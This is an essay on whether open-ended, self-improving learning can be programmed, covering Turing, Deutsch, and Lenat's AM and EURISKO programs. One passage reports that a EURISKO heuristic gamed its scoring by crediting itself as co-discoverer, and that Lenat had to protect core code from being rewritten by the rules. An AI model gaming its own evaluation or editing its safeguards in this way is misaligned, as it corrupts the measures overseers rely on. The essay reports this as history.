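# Whether open-ended learning with unlimited scope can be programmed

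## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

In open-ended learning, the learner keeps acquiring abilities that nobody listed at the start, with no fixed end point. People have wanted machines that learn this way since the field of artificial intelligence began, partly because programming every ability directly looked so laborious. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers working at his speed might write an adult mind in fifty years, provided they never had to discard any work. He thought it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) repeats the calculation and puts the effort of teaching at less than 1% of the effort of writing the adult mind directly.

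In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes him on this point.

Several writers have argued, or given grounds for arguing, that open-ended learning with unlimited scope cannot be programmed. A machine that learned this way would have to be able to learn anything, since its next improvement might require anything, and no programmer can specify "anything" in advance. Whether the claim is true depends largely on what "program" and "cannot" mean.

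### The argument in four steps

1. A system that improves itself without limit must be able to learn whatever its next improvement needs.
2. Nobody can put a bound on those needs beforehand, so the range of tasks the system can learn must be unbounded.
3. To program a system is to specify beforehand what it does across that whole range.
4. Nobody can specify an unbounded range.

Therefore nobody can program such a system.

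This is a reconstruction. The pieces come from writers with quite different purposes, and some of them reject the conclusion.

Step 1 is based on the idea of a "seed AI", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) coined in 1998. It means a program with general problem-solving ability slightly above the human level that designs better programs, which in turn design even better ones. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts that description as roughly what he meant, though by then he preferred to ask how a system's power grows with added resources and further optimisation.

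Hall calls a learning machine "universal" if it has reached a level at which it can improve itself without limit, which is what steps 1 and 2 together demand. He asks whether any such level exists. Sceptics call the belief that one does the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall distinguishes universality from human-level intelligence. If people built a machine as intelligent as themselves, it could presumably build another of the same level, but it wouldn't follow that either could go on improving forever. Yampolskiy's survey suggests why it might be hard to bound what a self-improving system needs to learn. In one of the two routes to self-improvement he describes, the system uses scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. If the next version depends on science that nobody has done, a list of what the system must learn would have to include the results of that science.

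People rarely argue for step 3, because it sounds like a plain description of what programmers do. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, complain that most robots and software agents depend on an engineer to design their behaviour for the situations he or she anticipates, and that such agents fail in others.

The best-known source for step 4 is the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that if you gave a program a list of acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, and it later printed one of them, it would have discovered nothing, because "you would already have created them yourself in order to write the specification". (The forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes the passage and disputes it at length.) In *How Organisms Come to Know the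 World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a similar argument from biology. Nobody can list beforehand the uses that an organism may find for things, they argue, so those uses "cannot be treated algorithmically". They conclude that AI research in its present algorithmic form cannot achieve true general intelligence. Deutsch, by contrast, holds that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that the laws of physics require objects to do. He makes this argument in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form.

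### One spam filter, written two ways

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) uses the example of an email spam filter to explain why people build learning systems.

One way to make a spam filter is to write rules. A rule might discard messages from unknown senders that contain "lottery", and another might discard messages that contain "l0ttery" with a zero. Jiang points out that the list of rules would be astronomically long, perhaps infinite, and that spammers' countermoves make the rules "impossible to fully specify in advance".

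The other way is to write a program that learns from labelled mail. In a simple version, close to one that Jiang describes, the programmer fixes a vocabulary, each word in it has a weight, and the filter records which of these words occur in each message. Suppose "lottery" has a weight of +2 and "meeting" has −1.5, and the filter discards any message that totals more than 1. A message that contains both words and no others from the vocabulary totals 0.5 and goes to the inbox. If a user then marks that message as spam, the training program raises both weights slightly. After thousands of such corrections, the filter separates good mail from bad fairly well, using weights that no programmer chose.

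The learner is the training program, as distinct from the abilities it produces, which here are a particular set of weights. A specification is a statement, made before a system runs, of what it must do. The rules specify the filter's behaviour message by message. The learning version also has a specification, but a much shorter one, which is to sort mail into two kinds and agree with the users' labels as often as possible.

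Scope is the range of tasks and situations in which a system can learn to perform well. This learner's scope is small. It can learn any distinction that a weighted sum over the listed words can make. It can't learn to detect "l0ttery" if that string isn't on the list, or spam whose text is inside an image, and no amount of labelled mail would teach it to play chess. A scope is unbounded when no list or limit fixed beforehand contains it. Hall insists that speed is separate from scope. A machine that reads a book in one second has the same scope as one that takes a week, if both can understand the same books.

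Every learner also needs an inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Here, the assumptions are that word order doesn't matter and that the evidence from separate words can be added together.

Jiang observes that supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, assumes that the designer has fully specified the task in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, makes the same assumption. In his thesis, he tries to relax this assumption with programs that generate their own training tasks. He lists representing a universal space of tasks in a program as an open problem.

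The spam filter's weights change but its learning procedure doesn't, so it does not improve itself in any interesting sense. Self-improvement means that a system changes itself so that it performs or learns better. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from self-modification that adds no ability, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code to escape detection. He also separates ordinary self-improvement, where returns soon diminish, from the recursive kind, where the improved system makes the next improvement and gets better at improving. An example of the ordinary kind is a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code, which might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after that. A recursively self-improving spam filter would rewrite its learning procedure so that it learned more from next month's mail, and the new procedure would then devise a better successor.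 In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

### Three meanings of "program"

Step 3 turns on a word with at least three uses, and the two filters show where they come apart.

Programming can mean writing the behaviour, as when someone writes rules for handling messages and decides what happens to each kind.

Programming open-ended learning can also mean writing the learner. Turing had this in mind with his child machine. Around 2000, the roboticist Juyang Weng and his colleagues, quoted by Sigaud and colleagues, wanted a "developmental program" for robots, with "tasks unknown at programming time" as one of its defining features. Whether this counts as programming is partly a matter of taste. The essay *Is deep learning a new kind of programming?* finds little difference between a written program and a trained one while they run, since both take inputs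 and compute outputs. The difference is that people write the logic of the first and obtain the second by fitting numbers to sample data.

To program a behaviour can also mean to guarantee it, so that someone can correctly say before the system runs what it will or will never do. A hospital might want a promise that the filter will never discard a test result. Writing the learner isn't enough to let a programmer make that promise. A programmer who writes the rules may be unable to make it either, once there are ten thousand interacting rules. Deutsch's remarks on programming mostly concern this meaning. He writes that with a creative machine we must "forget almost all existing connotations of the word 'programming'", that programming one already in operation would amount to educating it, and that a program constitutionally unable to break predetermined constraints would lack the creativity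 that makes it intelligent.

The conclusion depends on what "programming" means. If it means writing the behaviour itself, the argument, supposing it works, rules out an enormous rulebook. If it means writing a program that learns the behaviour, the argument also rules out Turing's child machine, which is a much bolder claim. If it means guaranteeing the behaviour, the machine may still be buildable, and the argument denies only that anyone could promise what it will do.

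### Four strengths of "infeasible"

"Cannot" is just as elastic. From strongest to weakest:

- A task is logically impossible if the request contradicts itself. "List today the spammers' tricks that nobody will think of before next year" is such a request, since whoever put a trick on the list would have thought of it. Deutsch's dark-matter example has the same shape.
- A problem is uncomputable if no program solves it in every case, however much time and memory it has. Take a filter that always judged correctly whether an attached program, if someone ran it, would ever send out mail. With such a filter one could also tell of any program whether it ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for all programs. Hall's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that finds any regularity in a string of symbols and that no computer can carry out exactly.
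- A problem is computable but intractable if a program would solve it, given more time than anyone will ever have. One could try every possible filter of 1,000 characters on the labelled mail, for a second each, and keep the best. With 100 characters to choose from, that makes 10^2000 candidates. Yampolskiy describes the equivalent for self-improvement: search all source code up to some size for a version that provably improves on the present one. The method is sure to find such a version if there is one, and is useless in practice.
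- A thing is beyond present engineering if nobody yet knows how to build it. A filter that understands a message as well as its recipient does was out of reach in the 1990s, and no theorem said it had to stay so. Deutsch put artificial general intelligence in this class in 2012, when he wrote that nobody was any better at programming it than Turing would have been.

Writers on the subject don't always say which of these claims they mean, so evidence for a weak one can be mistaken for evidence for a strong one. Roli and colleagues make a claim near the top of the list. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a theorem that supports a claim lower down. An agent that generalises to a wide range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its world, so training it is at least as hard as learning that model. The paper calls this "extremely hard" in open, unpredictable surroundings.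 If an agent can't feasibly learn such a model, nothing guarantees that it will succeed at long tasks, and it has to do some of its learning on the job, at a pace limited by the environment. This is a serious limit, but it is far from showing that programming open-ended learning involves a contradiction.

### Open-endedness

The most precise definition of "open-ended" in current use comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, game strategies or texts, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

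Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact of time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t. The two conditions are then:

- Novelty: for every t and every T later than t, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further on.
- Learnability: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

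Neither novelty nor learnability alone makes a system open-ended. A television showing random static is learnable, but once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them, and a student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable.

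Sigaud and colleagues prefer a simpler definition, which requires only that a process keep producing, over an infinite horizon, things that an observer considers new. But the two-part definition is still in use, for example in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes an open-ended system as one that continuously generates "novel and learnable challenges".

None of these definitions mentions scope, though an older usage does. In the earliest text that Sigaud and colleagues could find applying the word to intelligent machines, from 1969, Reader calls the range of tasks that the human intellect can master "open-ended (infinite)", which is a claim about how much a mind can learn. On the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a system can be open-ended while doing only one thing. Their example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that only plays Go. In training it kept finding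 strategies that surprised expert players. People who studied its play got better at beating it, but it kept producing new strategies that beat them too. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had a far wider scope, with some 25 billion task variants to practise on, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

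## Why did early self-improving programs stall?

Turing based his estimate of sixty programmers for fifty years on his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, which gives a total of roughly a billion digits. He expected a child's mind to take far fewer. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was small enough to program easily. Teaching would fill the sheets, and he assumed it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

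Hall adds a practical reason for starting with a child mind. An adult can still learn, form new concepts and think in metaphors, so anyone who wrote an adult mind directly would have to write those abilities too. If people can program them at all, they may as well do so first and leave the rest to the machine. Hall thinks Turing was optimistic about how much mechanism that would take.

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues made self-improvement one of seven topics in their proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that launched AI as a field. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and mentioned that people had already proposed some schemes for this. In 1958 McCarthy proposed a learning program called the Advice Taker. Hall credits it with inspiring substantial work on logic and planning, but says it never showed the general learning ability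 it was meant to have. He finds that later attempts at a general-purpose mind had much the same problem. Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area fixed beforehand, and those with a general reach gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in.

### How AM worked, and why it ran down

In Hall's view, two programs by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, AM and its successor EURISKO, came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. AM (1976) explored elementary mathematics, starting with about a hundred very incomplete concepts from set theory, such as union. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that within an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also came upon the theorem that a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way.

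AM stored each concept as a record with named slots. One slot contained the concept's definition, a small Lisp program that took any object and returned true or false. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of "set of sets", whose definition checks that an object is a set, and then that each of its elements is too. AM could change "set" to "list" throughout to get a program that recognised lists of lists. It would treat this program as the definition of a new concept, open a record for it, look for examples and then look for patterns in them.

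AM had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide these edits. Some proposed tasks, such as generalising a concept, which AM carried out in order of priority. Others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added concepts that rated well to its vocabulary and could then edit them further.

Many of the edits worked, and for years Lenat wasn't sure why. He eventually concluded that AM had been searching among small Lisp programs, not mathematical ideas. Many short Lisp programs define useful mathematics because McCarthy built Lisp on mathematical foundations, so a nearly blind edit to the code of one good concept often produced the code of another. Lenat writes that this makes AM's success look "much more like a fluke". He also played down its discovery of arithmetic, because AM already had the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing twice, and bags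 are the natural way to represent the numbers being added.

AM's edits happened to work well only while its definitions were short. As it built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits began to produce rubbish. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a useful variant of a two-line definition needs one particular edit out of fifty possible ones. Random trial finds it after about fifty attempts on average. If a half-page definition needs four such edits at once, the average rises to 50^4, or 6.25 million attempts, and most of the failures are broken programs that don't show which edits were right.

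### EURISKO and the rules that rewrite rules

Lenat first thought AM stalled because its heuristics suited the field it started in, and it couldn't discover powerful new ones for the fields it opened up. The remedy seemed simple because heuristics are also code. He would make them another subject for the program to explore, with the old heuristics editing each other.

The results were terrible, time after time. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of which ran to more than a page of Lisp, so the program faced from the start the problem that had stopped AM. Lisp had also happened to suit AM's mathematics, but it was not designed for expressing advice. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute both AM's success and the trouble with heuristics to how well Lisp suited each subject. They argue that how a program represents its concepts plays a crucial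 part in what theories it can form, and they ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts it discovers. If AM's success depended heavily on Lisp, part of the credit for its mathematics belongs to the people who designed the language.

To fix this, Lenat split the large IF and THEN blocks into dozens of narrower slots, each for one kind of test or action. The average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, and the edits began to produce good rules again. The new program was called EURISKO. In one experiment Lenat describes, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic advised generalising anything that often succeeds. EURISKO therefore made a copy of H12 in which an AND became an OR. The copy passed the preliminary check for relevance far more often but was useful in no additional cases. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would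 have prevented the mistake. After a trial period it kept two, including one against replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic.

EURISKO improved itself in the full sense, since it changed the rules by which it looked for new rules. Lenat had also stored its main control loop in editable form so that the program could improve that too, but he reports that the attempts always resulted in bugs. He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

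Some of the new rules exploited the scoring. One quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could edit any of the code, they could have edited any safeguard against this. Lenat eventually put a small core of code where no rule could change it. He limited EURISKO's ability to rewrite itself because the scores became meaningless without that limit.

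### What EURISKO found

The best-known result came from Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes hundreds of pages of rules and some fifty factors to weigh for every ship. Lenat added 146 concepts to EURISKO by hand to describe the game, and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships to start from. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and turned the differences between winner and loser into possible design rules, which it tested in further battles.

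After many such rounds, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles instead of one huge gun. Using a detailed mathematical model, the game's designers had favoured a fleet of about twenty giant ships, and most players brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

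Lenat acknowledges that EURISKO had found loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat also acknowledges that he guided the search, which took 1,300 hours of computing. Every morning he went through the night's output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%.

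The program also did well at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it evaluated about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat regretted that it found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

He listed conditions that a field must meet for such a program to succeed in it. One that affects scope is that the program must be able to carry out or simulate experiments, because otherwise it can't tell a good idea from a bad one. But a program that relies on a simulator can only rediscover, in some new form, the knowledge that went into the simulator. With a simulation of Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but not Einstein's laws. Traveller was ideal in this respect because its rulebook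 completely described its world, but no such rulebook exists for most of what a self-improving machine would need to know.

Lenat also concluded that to keep EURISKO from bogging down as AM had, the set of slots had to keep growing, by about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. EURISKO could sometimes change its own representation in this way without help, though Lenat says this happened rarely. For example, when its chip designs accumulated hundreds of parts each, it split the slot for parts into separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

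These early programs led to little further progress. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but notes that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". By the mid-1980s Lenat had a further explanation, that learning programs couldn't scale up without a large stock of everyday knowledge. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had run follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. The lack of such studies weakens any lesson drawn from the program, including Lenat's own. His account of Lisp is plausible, and the improvement after he switched to small slots supports it, but he also changed much else between AM and EURISKO.

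### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, sceptics had summed up this history as the "bootstrap fallacy", an idea with a strong following in AI and cognitive science. Hall, writing that year, grants that the sceptics are right about many particular learning machines, and sets out the arguments for and against their being right about all possible ones.

He begins the case against unlimited learning with animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but only up to a limit. Chimpanzees will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Perhaps people have a limit too, only a higher one. Children's language-learning phase ends, adults settle into a stable picture of the world, and nobody's intelligence grows explosively through feedback. If no known mind can learn without limit, the burden of proof falls on those who think some mind could.

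Besides AM and EURISKO, Hall points to automatic programming, the attempt to have programs write programs. It was a strong branch of AI until about 1980 but had largely disappeared by 2007. Its one strong survivor was genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, and Hall says it reached the same ceiling on complexity as AM. He relays his colleague Lou Steinberg's explanation that a specification much simpler than the finished code is useful only to a reader with arbitrary knowledge of the real world. For example, a request to a human programmer for a payroll system can be short because the programmer already knows what wages, months and taxes are.

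The last argument against the possibility of programming open-ended learning with unlimited scope is based on inductive bias, the assumptions a system uses to generalize. Under this argument, learning fast requires strong assumptions, which narrow what a system can learn, so any learner good enough to use must be limited.

Hall's evidence that open-ended learning is possible includes the theoretical ideal of Solomonoff induction and many people's feeling that they could learn anything given the time, but it consists mostly of things that already exist. For example, every living cell reproduces itself, though an engineer who knew no biology might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible because no factory can build a copy of itself.

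Evolution is a closer parallel to AM, because what it builds enlarges the space it then has to search. By the reasoning that explains why AM stalled, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so Hall infers that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows, and he thinks people could probably adapt that technique to software. The inference is reasonable, but the programs lacked that technique. Genetic programming copied mutation and selection from nature and still stalled. In one of Lenat's experiments, simulated animals hardly progressed under random mutation but improved quickly once heuristics guided the mutations so that, for example, thicker fur came with smaller ears. Lenat didn't know whether real genomes contain anything like these heuristics.

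Hall argues from human uniqueness that people and chimpanzees have fared very differently despite having nearly the same genes. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their tools stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and modern humans replaced them within about 6,000 years of arriving. Hall thinks such a gap requires a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain it. But a very wide ability with a limit people haven't yet reached would explain it just as well, since all the evidence comes from things people have already learned. Hall also warns that his main source on Neanderthals was out of date.

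Hall relies most on the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists have poor memories, get set in their ways and die, but science as a whole has none of these limits. It has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions, even inborn ones such as the idea that the ground is fixed and "down" is the same direction everywhere. This gives Hall a reply to the argument from inductive bias. Each scientist has a bias, often the wrong one, but a community can try many and keep whichever fits some part of the world. If people can build one machine with human intelligence, they can build a community of them, and that community could learn without limit. Hall concludes that unlimited learning is possible, and that science is an example of it and evolution possibly another.

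This argument is better than the others, but it has gaps. A few centuries of science with no upper bound in sight don't show that there is none. The reply about bias depends on variety, and a thousand copies of one program would share its blind spots unless someone found a way to make them differ. The argument also assumes that a machine can have human intelligence, which some people who deny that open-ended learning can be programmed wouldn't concede. It does establish that we can't infer what a well-organised group of minds can learn from the limits of individual minds, whether chimpanzee or human. Hall adds that if self-improvement needs a community of machines at the level of research scientists, it will start more slowly than people who fear a sudden takeoff expect.

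### How much the failures prove

Half a century of failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were few serious attempts. If there had been twenty independent attempts, each with a 14% chance of success, all twenty would still fail about one time in twenty. The real attempts were far from independent, since they shared methods and assumptions and ran on computers that were tiny by later standards. A run of failures like this can show that something is beyond present engineering, but not that a problem is uncomputable or that a request contradicts itself, because those claims cover programs that nobody has tried to write.

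One of Hall's own predictions shows how such extrapolation can go wrong. Because automatic programming was in such poor shape, he predicted that the first machines with human-level intelligence would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Language models can now write working code, so his prediction looks wrong.

The pattern in the failures is a better argument for the sceptics than their number. When AM stalled, Lenat diagnosed the fault and designed a new representation. When EURISKO's rules exploited loopholes, he protected part of the code, and when rules went wrong overnight, he removed them in the morning. The next big improvement kept coming from a person outside the program. This fits step 1 of the argument, that a self-improving system must be able to learn whatever its next improvement needs, since AM stopped when it needed something it couldn't learn. It also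 lends some support to step 2, that nobody can set a limit on those needs in advance. Lenat had full access to the code and years to study it, yet he changed his mind more than once about what AM had lacked.

The same record counts against step 3, the idea that to program a system is to specify beforehand what it does across its whole range. Lenat wrote a way of making changes and a way of judging them, and his programs produced results he had neither specified nor foreseen, such as lists of lists and a fleet of 96 slow ships with two spare crew members each. But they did so within ranges he had defined by hand, with 146 concepts for Traveller alone, so the record doesn't show that the method would work without such boundaries. It also doesn't test step 4, which says that nobody can specify an unbounded range, because the builders of these programs were trying to do without such a specification.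 Their programs stalled because the search outgrew the rules for guiding it.

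## Must a programmer be able to list in advance what the system will do?

The case for step 4, that nobody can specify an unbounded range of tasks, comes mostly from philosophy and biology, and little of it from experience with programs like EURISKO. David Deutsch argues from how people discover new explanations, Roli and colleagues from how living things find uses for what is around them, and Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith from the mathematics of complex systems, such as brains and turbulent fluids. Each identifies something nobody can write down in advance, but only Deutsch still expects a program to achieve open-ended learning one day.

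### Explanations that nobody has thought of yet

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch contrasts a thinking machine with a program that converts temperatures. A customer who wanted the converter could give the programmers a list of correct answers, such as 0°C for 32°F and 100°C for 212°F. A rule would be better, because subtracting 32 and multiplying by 5/9 gives the right answer for every temperature, including those not on the list.

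A list of outputs would be useless for Deutsch's dark-matter program, because it would already contain the discovery. He grants that the right algorithm would do instead, but *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as adding that writing this algorithm is exactly what the customer wanted the programmers to do. He therefore distinguishes listing undiscovered explanations, which is a contradiction in terms, from writing a rule that produces them, which just hasn't been done yet.

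In a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch goes further and writes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has "no specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed, testable criterion of a successful output for a given input. For a chess program, that criterion is checkmate. In his view, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, which it would create and revise as it went along.

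Deutsch concludes that AGI developers will have to drop the usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He compares using that method for AGI to a school teaching disobedience as a compulsory subject, with a test at the end of term.

In the same essay, Deutsch calls all thinking a form of computation, so he doesn't rule out thinking machines. He thinks the missing piece is a theory. *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it* (2024) quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes that nobody understands how creativity works, and that once somebody does, "programming it will not be difficult". He doesn't expect ordinary AI research to supply the theory. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, includes the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

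He thinks the answer could be short. In the version of the 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School published, he argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must be in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter in the forum thread pointed out that if intelligence requires four components and chimpanzees already have three, the genetic difference would contain only the fourth, and a programmer would still have to write the other three.

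Another commenter disputed the dark-matter argument, saying that a program could generate hypotheses at random, work out what each implies, compare the results with existing data and propose experiments to test the survivors. This would be very slow, but nobody would have to list the answer first. Someone replied that one could equally propose a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Someone else thought that calling creativity a "search" was about as useful as defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms.

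I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would also produce candidates easily but have difficulty telling early which ones deserve attention. AM had this problem when its definitions grew long. Comparing candidates with data helps, but a great many bad explanations fit the data, and Deutsch holds that no fixed criterion picks out the good ones.

Deutsch has nevertheless accepted a test for the finished product. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports a conversation on 24 September 2025 between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general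 intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that he agreed the test would be definitive. Neither of these two articles quotes his exact words, so the weaker version is safer.

Altman's test requires no list, because physicists could check a theory of quantum gravity without having known it beforehand, just as they checked Einstein's theory. This is consistent with what Deutsch wrote in 2019, when he accepted that people would know an AGI when they saw one and denied only that this would help them build it. Windows Central makes the fair objection that such a machine's scope could still be limited, since it could solve quantum gravity and be poor at most other things. Deutsch seems to put more weight on the story than on the physics,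 since The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion from simpler examples. They start from the affordance, a term introduced by the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is a possible use or obstacle that something in the environment presents to an agent with particular goals. A step affords climbing to someone who wants to go up, and a locked door is an obstacle to someone who wants to go in.

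A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab somebody. The three authors call its uses "indefinite" because nobody can know them all beforehand, though they don't insist that the uses are infinite. Each use depends on what somebody is trying to do and what else is available, and both change as people act. To stop a leak in the ceiling, for example, somebody might take a cork, which wasn't designed for that purpose, wrap it in a rag soaked in wax, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape.

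Knowing one use of an object does not let you deduce the others. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. You can infer from its use as a paperweight that it is heavy, but not that its corners can crack coconuts.

The step from here to computers goes as follows:

1. A program works with a predefined ontology, which is the stock of objects, properties and operations that its code can represent.
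2. It can reach only what follows from that stock, including new combinations of what is already there.
3. Nobody can list an object's uses beforehand, and no use follows from the others.
4. So some uses are outside the ontology of any given program, which therefore can't discover them.

Organisms discover such uses all the time. The authors infer that some of what organisms do is not computable, and that AGI is impossible for anything equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

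Their example for the second step is a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a given goal. It could find out that an engine block opens coconuts if the programmer had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the programmer would have done most of the discovering, much as in Deutsch's example. They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by the bricks' shapes. People with sticky tape and a cutter can also join bricks that don't fit and cut new shapes, so no list of parts covers everything they can make.

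People who answer yes don't think learning solves the problem. Someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black". Similarly, a statistical program that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights will never discover that they can also be used to crack coconuts.

A robot with a real engine block and a real coconut is no better off, in their view. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to know that this matters while the fact that the block slides left doesn't. If opening the nut takes several steps, none of which follows from the others, the robot has no score to improve along the way. It can't tell whether it is making progress until the nut opens, so it could succeed only by luck.

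They also cite artificial life, which tries to evolve digital organisms in a computer. In a simulation called Avida, the organisms evolved to live off each other as predators and parasites, and to exploit new sources of food. The authors reply that these sources were already possible food when the simulation was set up. They write that such simulations always stall at some level of complexity. Their argument would explain this, but so would simpler causes, including a search that grows too large, which is what stopped AM.

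In later work, Jaeger describes the contrast as one between "small" and "large" worlds. In a small world, such as a board game, somebody has already defined the problem and everything relevant to it. In a large world, an agent has to work out what is relevant before it can apply any rules. He holds that algorithms work only in small worlds and that every organism lives in a large one.

### Four objections that the authors consider

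Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, finds patterns that nobody listed in advance. They answer that the choice of data and the design of the training still contain an implicit ontology. Designers also supply the score that training maximises. Without a score or goal, they add, every accidental regularity would count as a discovery, so none would mean anything. The point about the score is better than the point about the ontology, because the choice of data may limit a network very little, as the modified spam filter below will show.

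Programs often surprise their makers, but those who argue that open-ended learning can't be programmed attribute the surprise to the observer's limits. A chess program's moves follow from the rules and the code, whether or not anyone can see how. That is true, but Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by whether a system's results stay new and learnable to an observer. A program can meet that definition even if every step is deterministic.

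They are more sympathetic to the objection that some future kind of machine might not have these limits. Their claim covers computers as we know them, and they mention robots made from living cells as one possible exception.

The objection they call "quite serious" is that an elaborate algorithm might imitate a living agent so well that no experiment could tell the two apart. They reply that their account of organisms is still preferable because it also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves. If it does, that is a reason to accept their theory of organisms, but not a reason to expect the imitation to fail. A machine that found new uses for things as readily as a crow or a person does would have the scope in question, whichever theory of organisms is correct.

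### Systems too complex to model

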